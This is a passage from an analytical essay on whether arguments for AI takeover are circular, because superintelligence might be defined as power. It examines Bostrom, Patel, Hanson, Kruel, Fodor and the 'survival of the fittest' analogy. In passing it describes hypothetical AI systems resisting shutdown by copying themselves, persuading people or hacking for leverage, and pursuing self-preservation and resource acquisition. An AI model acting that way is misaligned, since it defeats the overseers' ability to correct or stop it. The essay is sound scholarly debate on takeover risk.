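# Is a superintelligent agent powerful only by definition? The tautology objection to AI takeover arguments

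## The takeover argument and what it means to call it circular

The tautology objection is a criticism of arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could seize control of the world. Most such arguments rely on the claim that a superintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any human, would have the power to do so. Critics reply that this claim is true only by definition. If "superintelligent" means "extremely good at getting what one wants", then a superintelligent machine could of course take control if it wanted to, just as an unbeatable chess player would beat you. We would learn nothing from this about the machines engineers might actually build. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a recent version of the objection in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026).

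The worry about takeover is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He did not argue that a machine that wasn't docile would get its way, and seems to have taken it for granted.

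### The three premises

Takeover here means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes and in a way that humans cannot reverse. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls the effect on humans "disenfranchisement", meaning that AI systems, rather than people, play the key role in deciding how civilisation develops. In this sense, a human dictator would be disenfranchised as much as an electorate would.

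The standard argument for taking the possibility seriously has three premises.

1. The existence premise: someone will, or may well, build a superintelligent AI system.
2. The power premise: such a system would be able to take over if it tried.
3. The motive premise: such a system might well try.

The conclusion is that AI takeover is a real possibility, not a forecast that it will happen. Several of the premises are hedged with "may well", and the probability that all of them are true can be fairly small.

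The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the modern form of the argument. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares the intellect with people across domains that Bostrom leaves open, and does not mention control, victory or getting one's way. He describes ordinary general intelligence in similar terms, as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains.

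Bostrom has a separate term for the power premise, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the book's argument with superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage in separate premises. One premise is that people are likely to develop a superintelligence within decades to centuries. The next is that some superintelligent agent is then likely to acquire a decisive strategic advantage, so that no power on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased. Because Fodor states the second claim separately, with its own "likely", a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

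Whether an agent has a decisive strategic advantage also depends on its opposition and its position, not just its mind. The glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be sufficient today. An agent's position is whatever it has apart from skill, such as money, access, office, allies and the trust of others. Power, understood as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes even when others resist, comes from skill and position together.

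Some writers think world domination is too high a threshold. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a lower one, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system might turn on its makers just to gain more freedom to act, or it might launch a plan too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. The lower threshold makes a premise about harm easier to defend, but it doesn't support the power premise as stated above, because a machine that can do terrible damage may still be unable to govern anything afterwards.

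The evidence for the existence premise includes a 2023 survey, cited by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. They add that estimates of the arrival date have since moved much closer. The usual argument that such AI would lead to superintelligence is Good's explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, though people dispute how strong this argument is. The survey matters for the tautology objection because its estimates are about performance on tasks and do not include a probability that the system could overpower a government.

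The motive premise rests mainly on two theses from Bostrom's (2012) *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Both theses have critics, and Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. But the tautology objection is not about what a machine would want, so the motive premise needs no further discussion here.

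### How the power premise usually goes by

The power premise often gets very little space compared with the other two. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for a handbook, Müller (2020) explains the fear of extinction by saying that superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, may decide to end it, and "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". The last clause contains the whole power premise, and the only support for it is the phrase "given their superior intelligence". Müller is sceptical of the story he is summarising. In the previous paragraph, he complains that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence is a single scale on which every agent can be ranked, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. Yet he still moves from intelligence to power in half a sentence,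 which suggests how natural the step feels.

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues introduce artificial superintelligence as "by definition far more capable" than AI at human level, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Later they compare the hope of controlling a determined superintelligence to the idea that small children could control an adult. Just before that comparison, they describe how a system might resist shutdown by copying itself across the internet, persuading people to leave it running, or hacking into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. But much of the passage's persuasive force comes from the comparison, which can mislead because it mixes intelligence with other advantages. An adult who controls a roomful of five-year-olds is cleverer than they are, but she is also bigger, owns the house, holds the keys and has the law on her side.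 If she had only her cleverness, and was locked in the cellar while the children held the key, the outcome would be less obvious. She may well talk her way out, but we would have to work out how.

An exchange in the same paper comes close to the tautology objection. The political scientist James Fearon had asked how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a good answer to the view that inconceivable things don't happen, but it doesn't supply the definition Fearon asked for. Without one, it is hard to know which probability the two sides disagree about.

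*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the argument. In this version, people fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI, the AI adopts self-preservation and resource acquisition as intermediate goals, it improves itself until it is more intelligent than we are, and it resists when its makers try to correct it. The paper then lists a superintelligence's advantages in strategic planning, processing speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion, and concludes from this "vast cognitive superiority" that regaining control would be virtually impossible. The list is more useful than the phrase "given their superior intelligence" because one can ask how much each advantage would help and against whom. However, the paper still gives little argument for why these advantages would make control virtually impossible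 to regain.

None of this shows that the power premise lacks support. Bostrom starts from history. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and as a result the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on them. The argument extrapolates from this. If a modest cognitive advantage made one species dominant, a much larger one should give a machine a great deal of power. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8: Cognitive Superpowers* notes that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the premise about human dominance. A participant in the discussion beneath it asked why general intelligence should get the credit when the decisive improvement might have been in storing and passing on information. Both are objections to an empirical claim and could not be raised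 against a tautology.

Bales outlines a different case for the power premise. AI systems might come to outperform people in many domains, might outnumber them, and might already be part of military and economic systems because people put them there. If they could coordinate, they might then be able to seize more power. In this case, much of their power comes from positions humans gave them, and less comes from intelligence alone. Bales calls even the book-length treatments "very far from decisive". In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher had already named the power premise the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and looked for evidence to support it. So some writers have treated the premise as a claim that could turn out false, though others treat it as obvious.

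### Four faults that people call "circular"

People who are suspicious of the power premise tend to use the word "circular", by which they may mean any of four faults. Each fault needs a different fix.

A tautology, in the loose sense common in these debates, is a statement that is true purely because of what its words mean, such as "tomorrow's winner will be whoever finishes first". You can assert this without knowing who has entered the race or whether it will take place. (Logicians use the word more narrowly, for statements that are true because of their logical form, such as "it will rain or it won't".) A valid argument may contain a tautology, but a tautology carries no information about the world, so any such information in the conclusion has to come from another premise. The power premise would be a tautology if "superintelligent" meant "able to prevail over all opposition".

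An argument begs the question when only someone who already believes its conclusion has any reason to accept the support offered for it. Suppose a salesman tells a customer that he never lies and, when asked for proof, gives his word. His claim is substantive and might even be true, but his word is evidence only to someone who already believes he never lies. Someone arguing about AI would make the same mistake if they dismissed every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it and, when asked why, replied that a machine that failed to do so would not be a superintelligence.

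Equivocation happens when a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. An example is "Kim is a poor driver; poor people are entitled to housing benefit; so Kim is entitled to housing benefit." Each premise may be true on its own reading of "poor", but no single reading makes both premises true and the conclusion follow. In the takeover argument, the word that might shift is "intelligent". A writer might establish the existence premise by citing results on exams and programming tasks, then defend the power premise with a notion of intelligence that already includes the ability to win wars.

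Finally, an explanation can be empty because it only renames the thing it was meant to explain, as when someone says a man can't sleep because he has insomnia. This hints that the cause is in him and not, say, noise from the neighbours, but it gives no mechanism and would not help a doctor choose a treatment. "The system would get past the guards because it is so much smarter than they are" can be empty in the same way. The listener needs to know how the system would get past them, and "smarter" may be just a label for the fact that it has some way to do so.

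### What a definition can and cannot do

Tautology and question-begging are distinct, but one can produce the other, and a little notation shows how. Let S stand for "superintelligent" and T for "able to take over if it tried". The first two premises are then:

- some system that is S will exist;
- every system that is S is T.

Together, the existence and power premises imply an interim conclusion, that some system that is T will exist, which the argument then combines with the motive premise. If we define S as T, the power premise becomes "every system that is T is T", which nobody can deny. But the existence premise becomes "some system that is T will exist", which is the interim conclusion itself. The argument is still valid, but it no longer gives a doubter any reason to change her mind, because whatever made her doubt the interim conclusion now makes her doubt the existence premise too.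 The definition therefore shifts the burden of proof from the power premise to the existence premise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives an 80 per cent chance that engineers will build a system that far outperforms people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and a 30 per cent chance that such a system, once built, could take over. If no lesser system could take over, the chance that engineers will build a system that could is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent. She may then decide to reserve the word "superintelligent" for systems able to take over. The power premise, that a superintelligent system could take over, rises to 100 per cent. The existence premise, that one will be built, falls to 24 per cent, and the product is still 24 per cent. The redefinition does no harm if she changes both numbers. But if she multiplies the 80 per cent from the old meaning by the 100 per cent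 from the new one, her estimate rises to 80 per cent, more than three times what it was, although she has learned nothing new.

The takeover argument depends on whether there is a single sense of "superintelligent" on which the existence premise and the power premise are both substantive and supported. A premise is substantive if it could turn out to be false, and supported if there is evidence for it that someone who doubted the conclusion could accept. Finding a definition that makes the power premise certain therefore does not defend the argument, though pointing out that somebody has used such a definition does not refute it either.

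How much of the power premise is true by Bostrom's definition depends on what counts as a domain of interest. If the domains are mathematics, programming and the sciences, the definition does not directly imply anything about power, and the power premise needs an argument. If they include persuading officials, running an army and outmanoeuvring political rivals, the definition already contains much of the power premise, and anyone who asserts the existence premise also asserts that part.

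## The objection that superintelligence is powerful only by definition

Patel published his essay on 16 May 2026, after a conversation in which somebody asked him what intelligence is. He said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thought the question had exposed a flaw in his definition. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

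One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstractions, the kind people use to solve equations or rotate shapes in their heads. But the most powerful people aren't the most skilled at this. Patel remarks that "the physicists are not running the world", and suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

The first definition makes the power premise trivially true. Under the second, the premise needs evidence that human history doesn't obviously provide. Patel adds that AI companies are making their systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is only weakly related to having power. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

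The Stalin example does show a flaw in the definition Patel first gave. Stalin was far better able to achieve his goals at sixty-six, when he had just won a world war, than at twenty, when he had just left a seminary in Tiflis. His brain can't have improved much in between, but he had gained a party, a secret police and the Red Army. A definition that counts this change as a gain in intelligence measures his position as well as his skill. The natural repair is to compare how well different agents would do from the same starting point, and to do this for many starting points. The formal measure proposed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over many environments, works roughly like this. Stalin might still score well under such a definition, but his power would no longer automatically put him first.

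The remark about physicists is weaker than it looks, because the cleverest people could be almost entirely absent from government even if intelligence helped a great deal in getting there. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is a strong link by the standards of social science. The most powerful person in a population of a million would be nearly five standard deviations above average in power, but we should expect that person to be only half as far above average in intelligence, with an IQ of about 136. About 7,500 people would be cleverer. One of Patel's readers made the point by asking whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

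Some definitions fall between the two that Patel considers. A person can be good at persuading, negotiating, planning and judging character without winning every contest in which these skills help. A reader of the copy on the EA Forum suggested that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding of the world with a politician's feel for people. If we count social skills as part of intelligence, the power premise becomes easier to believe but could still be false. Anyone who asserts the existence premise must then show that machines are acquiring social skills as well as mathematical ones.

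### Betterness and magic

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar charge fifteen years earlier in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a parody in which someone discovers the basics of a grand unified theory of betterness. The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at the theory itself. After a few rounds of this, he can start a better business, run a better election campaign or raise a better army, and one way or another he soon rules the world. In Hanson's parody, it would therefore seem very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

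Hanson argues that nobody worries about someone discovering a general theory of how to make things better, because we have little reason to think such a theory exists. He objects that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean roughly "betterness", or at least "mental betterness". When we call a person, a firm or a nation intelligent, he argues, we mean that it is good at many useful things, and the word doesn't pick out any single further ability. Raising its general intelligence therefore means improving at many different things at once, which is usually slow and hard. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, since a drugged person gets better at nearly everything when the drug wears off.

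Hanson had made the same parody argument about cities in 2010. By one estimate he cites, land in the New York area was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised. Yet nobody expects a theorist to discover the deep mathematics of cities, build one vastly better than New York and use the profits to conquer everyone else. Cities work well when people get lots of details right, and he thinks minds are similar.

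Hanson's objection challenges the existence premise as much as the power premise. He grants that someone with unlimited general betterness would rule the world, but he doubts that any one machine will acquire it quickly. An obvious reply is that improvement doesn't require a theory. Engineers can copy a program, change the copy, test whether it does better and keep the better version, which nobody can do with a city or a person.

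Evidence since 2011 has also weakened Hanson's claim that there is no general thing to improve. Developers found that making neural networks larger and giving them more data improved translation, programming and exam performance together, without a separate theory for each. This fits what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls "the bitter lesson", that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise about a particular task. Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, argues that treating intelligence as a real and fairly general quantity has been the most fruitful way to think about AI, and that people who try to think differently build worse systems. It doesn't follow that the ability to raise armies and win elections will improve along with translation and programming, and Hanson's parody depends on those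 abilities too.

The blogger Alexander Kruel made the point about explanation more forcefully in *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the modern takeover argument developed. He proposed two exercises. The first is to delete "intelligence" from a sentence and see whether anything is lost. The claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology, and so take over the world, becomes the claim that it will take over by inventing nanotechnology. The second is to replace the word with "magic". The claim that an AI will use its superior intelligence to gain vast new capabilities within weeks becomes the claim that it will use magic to do so. The two versions fit the same outcomes, and neither describes how anything would happen.

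The neuroscientist Erik Hoel similarly objects, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, that the superintelligence of thought experiments has magical traits far beyond enhanced intelligence. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who believe in the danger treat intelligence as a black box that can produce any amount of novelty.

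Kruel's deletion exercise proves less than he hoped. The sentence about nanotechnology loses nothing in the deletion because it already states a method. One commenter tried the exercise on a sentence that states no method, in which the AI takes over "by using its superhuman intelligence to do something totally unforeseeable". The deletion does remove information here, because nearly all of the countless unforeseeable things a machine could do are useless for taking over the world, and the word "intelligence" at least names an ability to find the useful ones.

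Alexander, who commented on LessWrong as Yvain, gave the best reply. "The cheetah will win the race because it is very fast" is a real explanation because it rules out others, such as a head start or competitors who weren't trying. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. An explanation can be worth having even if a deeper one is available, such as one about the cheetah's muscles and metabolism. In Alexander's view, an explanation is empty only when it explains something at one level by pointing to something else at the same level.

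In a further post, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel objected that nobody can estimate the probability or the size of an AI's advantage from a concept as vague as intelligence. He compared the use of the concept to the way *Star Trek* scripts were written. According to Ron Moore, who had worked on the series, the writers put the word "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution, and consultants filled in something suitable later. The cheetah analogy doesn't answer this version of the objection. We can measure how fast a cheetah and a gazelle run before any hunt, and predict fairly well which gazelles are at risk. We don't yet have a comparable measure of superintelligence, at least for a contest over control of a country.

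### When the definition includes victory

Some people who fear AI takeover define their terms to include the ability to beat humanity. Without such examples, it would be unfair to call the takeover argument circular just because critics can imagine a circular version.

Contributors to LessWrong have proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" as a name for an AI that could strategically outthink humanity as a whole. They wanted a new term partly because people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. They also suspected that an AI which merely outclassed every individual human, as Bostrom's definition requires, might not be very threatening, and that we could build one without everyone dying. Other contributors objected that "overwhelmingly" is an odd word to attach to "intelligent", because whether an AI overwhelms us depends on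 our countermeasures as well as on its mind. One of them suggested "takeover-capable AI" as a more explicit name.

A term can include power in its definition as long as people keep track of that. Someone who claims that an overwhelming superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone has already assumed, by calling it overwhelming, that it would be powerful. They still have to show that somebody will build one, and evidence that somebody will build a superintelligence that isn't powerful by definition isn't enough.

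People find this hard to keep track of in practice, as a dispute about Dario Amodei shows. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long predicted very powerful AI. RobertM (2026), in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, argues that he nevertheless doesn't believe in superintelligence. By believing in it, RobertM roughly means thinking both that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large further gains in the ability to steer the world and that building a system with that much intelligence is practical.

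A commenter asked RobertM why he hadn't simply written that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does. The commenter pointed out that Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, large numbers of minds working together, and quality of thought, and that by each he means something much smarter than we are. Many people who use the word expect enormous effects but don't include them in the definition. RobertM replied that he was using "superintelligence" loosely for a bundle of concepts and beliefs about the world, including the belief that vast differences in intelligence can produce magical-seeming results very quickly.

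Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Keith Schacht, in *Dario on AGI*, praises as one of the best descriptions he has read. Amodei describes these geniuses by their skill, saying each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. When another commenter said that a country of geniuses obviously counts as superintelligence, RobertM conceded that his stated definition didn't rule it out, but said it wasn't what he meant and declined to define the term further that night.

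On Bostrom's definition, Amodei and RobertM could agree on the existence premise, that superintelligence is coming, and disagree about how much power it would bring. If the word is used in RobertM's looser way, they seem to disagree about whether superintelligence is coming at all. A reader who misses the difference might conclude that Amodei doubts AI will progress quickly, when he mostly doubts that the world would change quickly in response.

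### Where the burden of proof goes

If a writer defines a superintelligence as a system that can prevail over all opposition, the whole argument depends on the existence premise, which becomes the claim that someone will build such a system.

People usually support the existence premise with AI systems' high scores on difficult tests, the trend of scores rising as developers add computing power and data, and the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), for example, discusses current trends in AI capabilities, how far AI could keep improving, and how much research effort AI could add once it matches human cognition. It discusses AI takeover separately and later, as one of several "grand challenges", alongside highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power.

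All of this is evidence of skill. In a typical test, somebody sets the model a problem, gives it what it needs and marks the answer, and no opponent tries to stop it. A trend line only extends the quantity it plots, so a graph of exam scores predicts higher exam scores. Self-improvement could carry a system far beyond anything we can test today, but a system that speeds up AI research will produce successors that are better at whatever the researchers, human or artificial, select for. If they select for research ability, someone would still have to explain how that ability turns into control over ports, power stations and police forces.

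Skill might lead to power through technology and industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an intelligence explosion followed by a technology explosion and then an industrial explosion, and an AI that designed the best weapons and ran the factories would be in a strong position. But its power would then depend on who owns the weapons and factories, who guards them and how quickly anyone can build more, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't cover any of this.

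Superintelligence can be defined by capability, as far outperforming people on cognitive tasks, or by power, as being able to prevail over all opposition. The evidence supports the claim about capability, but the argument requires the claim about power. Someone who defines superintelligence by capability has to infer power from capability in the power premise, where everyone can see the step. Someone who defines it by power has to make the same inference while defending the existence premise, where readers are more likely to miss it because they think they are reading about whether AI will keep improving.

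This moves the burden of proof and leaves the conclusion where it was. Recall the person who gave an 80 per cent chance to C and a 30 per cent chance to W given C. That example assumed that no lesser system could take over. Now let her drop the assumption, and suppose that if nobody builds a system that satisfies C, there is still a 5 per cent chance of one that could take over because people have put it in charge of enough weapons and infrastructure. Then

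P(W) = P(C) × P(W | C) + P(not C) × P(W | not C) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

If she learns that a famous book defined its terms badly, she has no reason to change the 5 per cent, because it never depended on superintelligence. She may have to withdraw the 30 per cent if the definition was her only reason for it. Withdrawing it would not mean setting it to zero, and a better argument might support a higher figure as easily as a lower one.

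A critic who says only that the power premise lacks support has nothing further to prove. But Patel also says that the skills AI companies are training are not strongly correlated with power. That is a claim about the world, and he needs to support it. Its truth depends on how machines with those skills would fare, which neither he nor believers in the premise can work out from a definition of intelligence.

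### Opium and the survival of the fittest

"It would win because it is superintelligent" looks like the kind of empty explanation that philosophers have long called a "dormitive virtue". The phrase comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", or sleep-inducing power, which only restates that opium makes people sleep.

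The candidate's answer does imply that the cause is in the opium and that another dose would work tomorrow. In the early nineteenth century the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium, and in the 1970s researchers identified the receptors in the nervous system to which morphine binds. So opium did have a sleep-inducing power, and that power had a chemical basis that could be investigated. The candidate's mistake was to name the power as though he had found its basis.

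A commenter on Kruel's post made a similar point about iron ore. Before modern chemistry, people could only describe iron ore by how it looked and by the fact that it yielded iron. This didn't explain why the rock yielded iron, but the description was still useful because a prospector could recognise the rock before anyone smelted it. If he could have identified iron ore only by extracting iron from it, he couldn't have helped anyone decide where to dig.

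Biologists have faced the same complaint about "survival of the fittest", a phrase that Herbert Spencer coined and Darwin adopted. If the fittest are defined as those that survive, natural selection seems to amount to the claim that survivors survive. The philosopher Karl Popper thought for a time that Darwinism was close to a tautology, but he changed his mind in the late 1970s.

Robert Brandon, in "Adaptation and Evolutionary Theory" (1978), and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in "The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness" (1979), gave what became the standard reply. They argued that an organism's fitness is its propensity, or disposition, to survive and reproduce in a particular environment, not its actual success in doing so. Mills and Beatty defined an individual's fitness as its expected number of offspring, with each possible number weighted by its probability. An animal with an even chance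 of leaving no offspring or six has a fitness of three, although it will never leave exactly three.

In an example they borrowed, identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them, and the survivor goes on to have offspring. If fitness were actual reproductive success, the survivor would have been much fitter than its twin, which is absurd, because they were physically alike and faced the same risks. On the propensity view, they were equally fit and one was unlucky. So "the fitter organism left more offspring" can be false, which means it isn't a tautology.

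A propensity also has a physical basis. Salt is soluble in water because of its crystal structure, which chemists can examine in a dry sample. A dark moth on a soot-blackened tree is fitter than a pale one because birds have trouble seeing it, and we can compare the colours of moth and bark before any bird arrives. Because fitness has these independent grounds, it can explain survival without being the same thing as survival.

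Brandon recognised a limit to this reply. His general principle is that if one organism is better adapted than another to an environment, it will probably leave more offspring there. This principle has very little biological content by itself. Brandon treated it as a schema, which yields testable claims when biologists fill in the details of a particular case, as with the moths. So the propensity view explains how biologists can discover particular instances of the slogan about the fittest, though it doesn't make the slogan itself a discovery.

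### What intelligence would have to consist of

If intelligence is a disposition to succeed, we should be able to separate it from success, as Mills and Beatty separated fitness from survival. The discussion of Kruel's post contains an example similar to that of the twins and the lightning. A general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and claims to be a genius, but one in sixteen ordinary generals would do as well by luck. Another commenter calculated that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the four wins would raise the chance that the general was skilled to about 93 per cent. The figure is nearer 94 if a skilled general always wins. But the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one general in a hundred has the skill, the same four victories leave the chance at about 14 per cent.

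The commenter suggested looking for other evidence, such as the general's grades at West Point, how well he played chess, and what other generals thought of his tactics. This is the right kind of evidence because we could collect it before the next battle. But grades and chess are still performances. To find the equivalent of the moth's colour, we have to ask what makes those performances possible.

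Some of the properties that might underlie intelligence are easy to measure in machines. Another participant in the same discussion listed speed, working memory and storage, freedom from sleep and boredom, direct access to databases, and the ability to correct mistakes in one's own code. The number of copies that can run at once could be added to the list. Engineers can check most of these without giving a system a chance to gain political power. So "intelligence" refers to more than winning, and the charge of a dormitive virtue fails if it means otherwise.

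Alexander's later essay offers a different kind of independent ground for the power premise. He thinks concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would beat her at lifting free weights, using a weight machine and many other things, and that someone who had seen a few of these contests could predict the rest. It doesn't require a mysterious essence of strength. If intelligence is like strength, then performance on some mental tasks is evidence about performance on others that nobody has tested. The power premise then depends on whether gaining and keeping control is one of the correlated tasks, because a correlation that covers some tasks may not cover others. Tyson's lifts would help predict who would win at arm-wrestling but would be little help in predicting who would win an election.

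We know how dark wings lead to the moth's success. Birds spot it less often, so it lives longer and has more offspring. The power premise needs a similar account of how speed, memory and the other grounds lead to control, and a list of the grounds doesn't provide one. One of Kruel's readers imagined a duplicate Earth on which people have fifteen slots of working memory instead of about seven, live to 140 and stay in education until they are 45. Suppose one of them arrives here at the age of 50, looking 25. Even though we know exactly what her advantages are, we don't know whether she would take over the world or flirt with radical politics, get arrested at a riot, appear briefly in the news and never do anything notable again.

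Alexander answered by comparing humans with less intelligent minds. A dog would make a terrible general, and teaching it strategy wouldn't help. A chimpanzee would be nearly as bad, and a five-year-old child not much better. More intelligence keeps helping up to the ordinary human level, and Alexander expected it to keep helping beyond that. He called this an "antiprediction" because it would be more surprising if the pattern stopped exactly at our level. His argument is empirical, so unlike a tautology, it can be challenged on the facts. Kruel replied that humans can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time, so a machine might be faster and less biased without surpassing us as we surpass dogs. Someone else answered that a machine a billion times faster would be different enough from us.

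The disagreement over AI takeover is partly about the world rather than about minds. An organism's fitness depends on its environment. A dark moth in a wood of clean birches, for example, is easy for predators to see. An AI's takeover capability similarly depends on its situation, and we can define it as the system's chance of success if it attempted takeover from a stated position against stated opposition. The same system could have a high takeover capability if it ran a country's communications and almost none if it ran on one isolated computer under guard.

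Some environments also put a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. Draughts, as the same discussion noted, is a draw with perfect play, so anyone who could look up the right moves would draw against an opponent of unlimited intelligence. In an interview quoted beneath RobertM's post, Amodei said that the ceiling in chess and Go is extremely high, but that the real world has many limits because you eventually have to try things out, and you have to comply with laws or change them. He proposed treating the marginal productivity of intelligence as economists treat that of land and labour. RobertM's allies answered that we have no idea how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data and experiments. Even if Amodei is right about medicine, he may be wrong about takeover, because an AI seizing power wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval. The benefit it would get from extra intelligence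 depends on how governments, markets and armies respond to an attack, and we can't find that out by studying the AI alone.

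## The objection that the argument changes what it means by intelligence

A writer who doesn't define intelligence to include victory can still go wrong by using more than one definition. Suppose she uses "intelligent" in one sense when she predicts that engineers will build a superintelligent machine, in another when she says nobody could control it, and in a third when she says it might want anything at all. Each claim may be plausible in its own sense, but she is equivocating, as in the earlier example of the poor driver. Several critics say that the takeover argument has this fault, and that no single sense of the word would support all of it.

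### Three senses in one book

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor complains that Bostrom says little in his book about what intelligence is and moves between three conceptions of it. The first is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform. The second is a single quantity, rather like IQ, that measures how effective a mind is in general. The third is planning skill, which covers prediction and working out the means to an end. Someone can be intelligent in one of these senses but not another. For example, IQ tests mostly measure mathematical, spatial and verbal reasoning, and someone can be good at those but bad at planning.

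Fodor then asks which conception each step of Bostrom's argument needs. The intelligence explosion starts from a machine that surpasses us at cognitive tasks in general, and so at building AI. This uses breadth. Bostrom then supposes that the more intelligent the machine is, the faster its intelligence grows. In the simplest case,

dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I(0) × e^(kt),

where I is the machine's intelligence, t is time and k is a positive constant. Intelligence then keeps doubling at regular intervals. But I has to be a single number, and if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, Fodor sees no such number to put into the equation. If intelligence is a single quantity, he has a different worry, which is that a machine might reason abstractly and pass IQ tests while being useless at building AI.

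In the next step, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. With these it could escape its constraints and would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fodor thinks this step requires a broad conception of intelligence, because planning skill alone wouldn't give a machine a command of language or a talent for manipulating people. Yet Bostrom also says that a superintelligence could have a goal as odd as filling the universe with paperclips. Fodor thinks this claim requires the narrower conception of intelligence as planning skill, because the full range of human cognitive abilities includes pondering moral dilemmas and criticising one's own desires.

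Fodor puts his verdicts in a table, and admits that they are vague and subjective.

| Step in Bostrom's argument | If intelligence is breadth | If it is a single quantity | If it is planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine improves very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
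| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column says "likely" all the way down, and Fodor considers this fatal.

Fodor's table makes a stronger claim than his reasoning supports. He argues that if intelligence is a bundle of skills, we have no reason to expect very quick improvement, and in the table he then rates quick improvement "highly unlikely". But lacking a reason to expect something doesn't give us a reason to expect that it won't happen.

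A commenter on the post called the single quantity "a red herring", because an AI could make self-reinforcing progress on several variables at once. A small example shows that this is right. Suppose a machine has two research skills, a and b, say programming and designing experiments, and each speeds up the growth of the other:

da/dt = kb and db/dt = ka.

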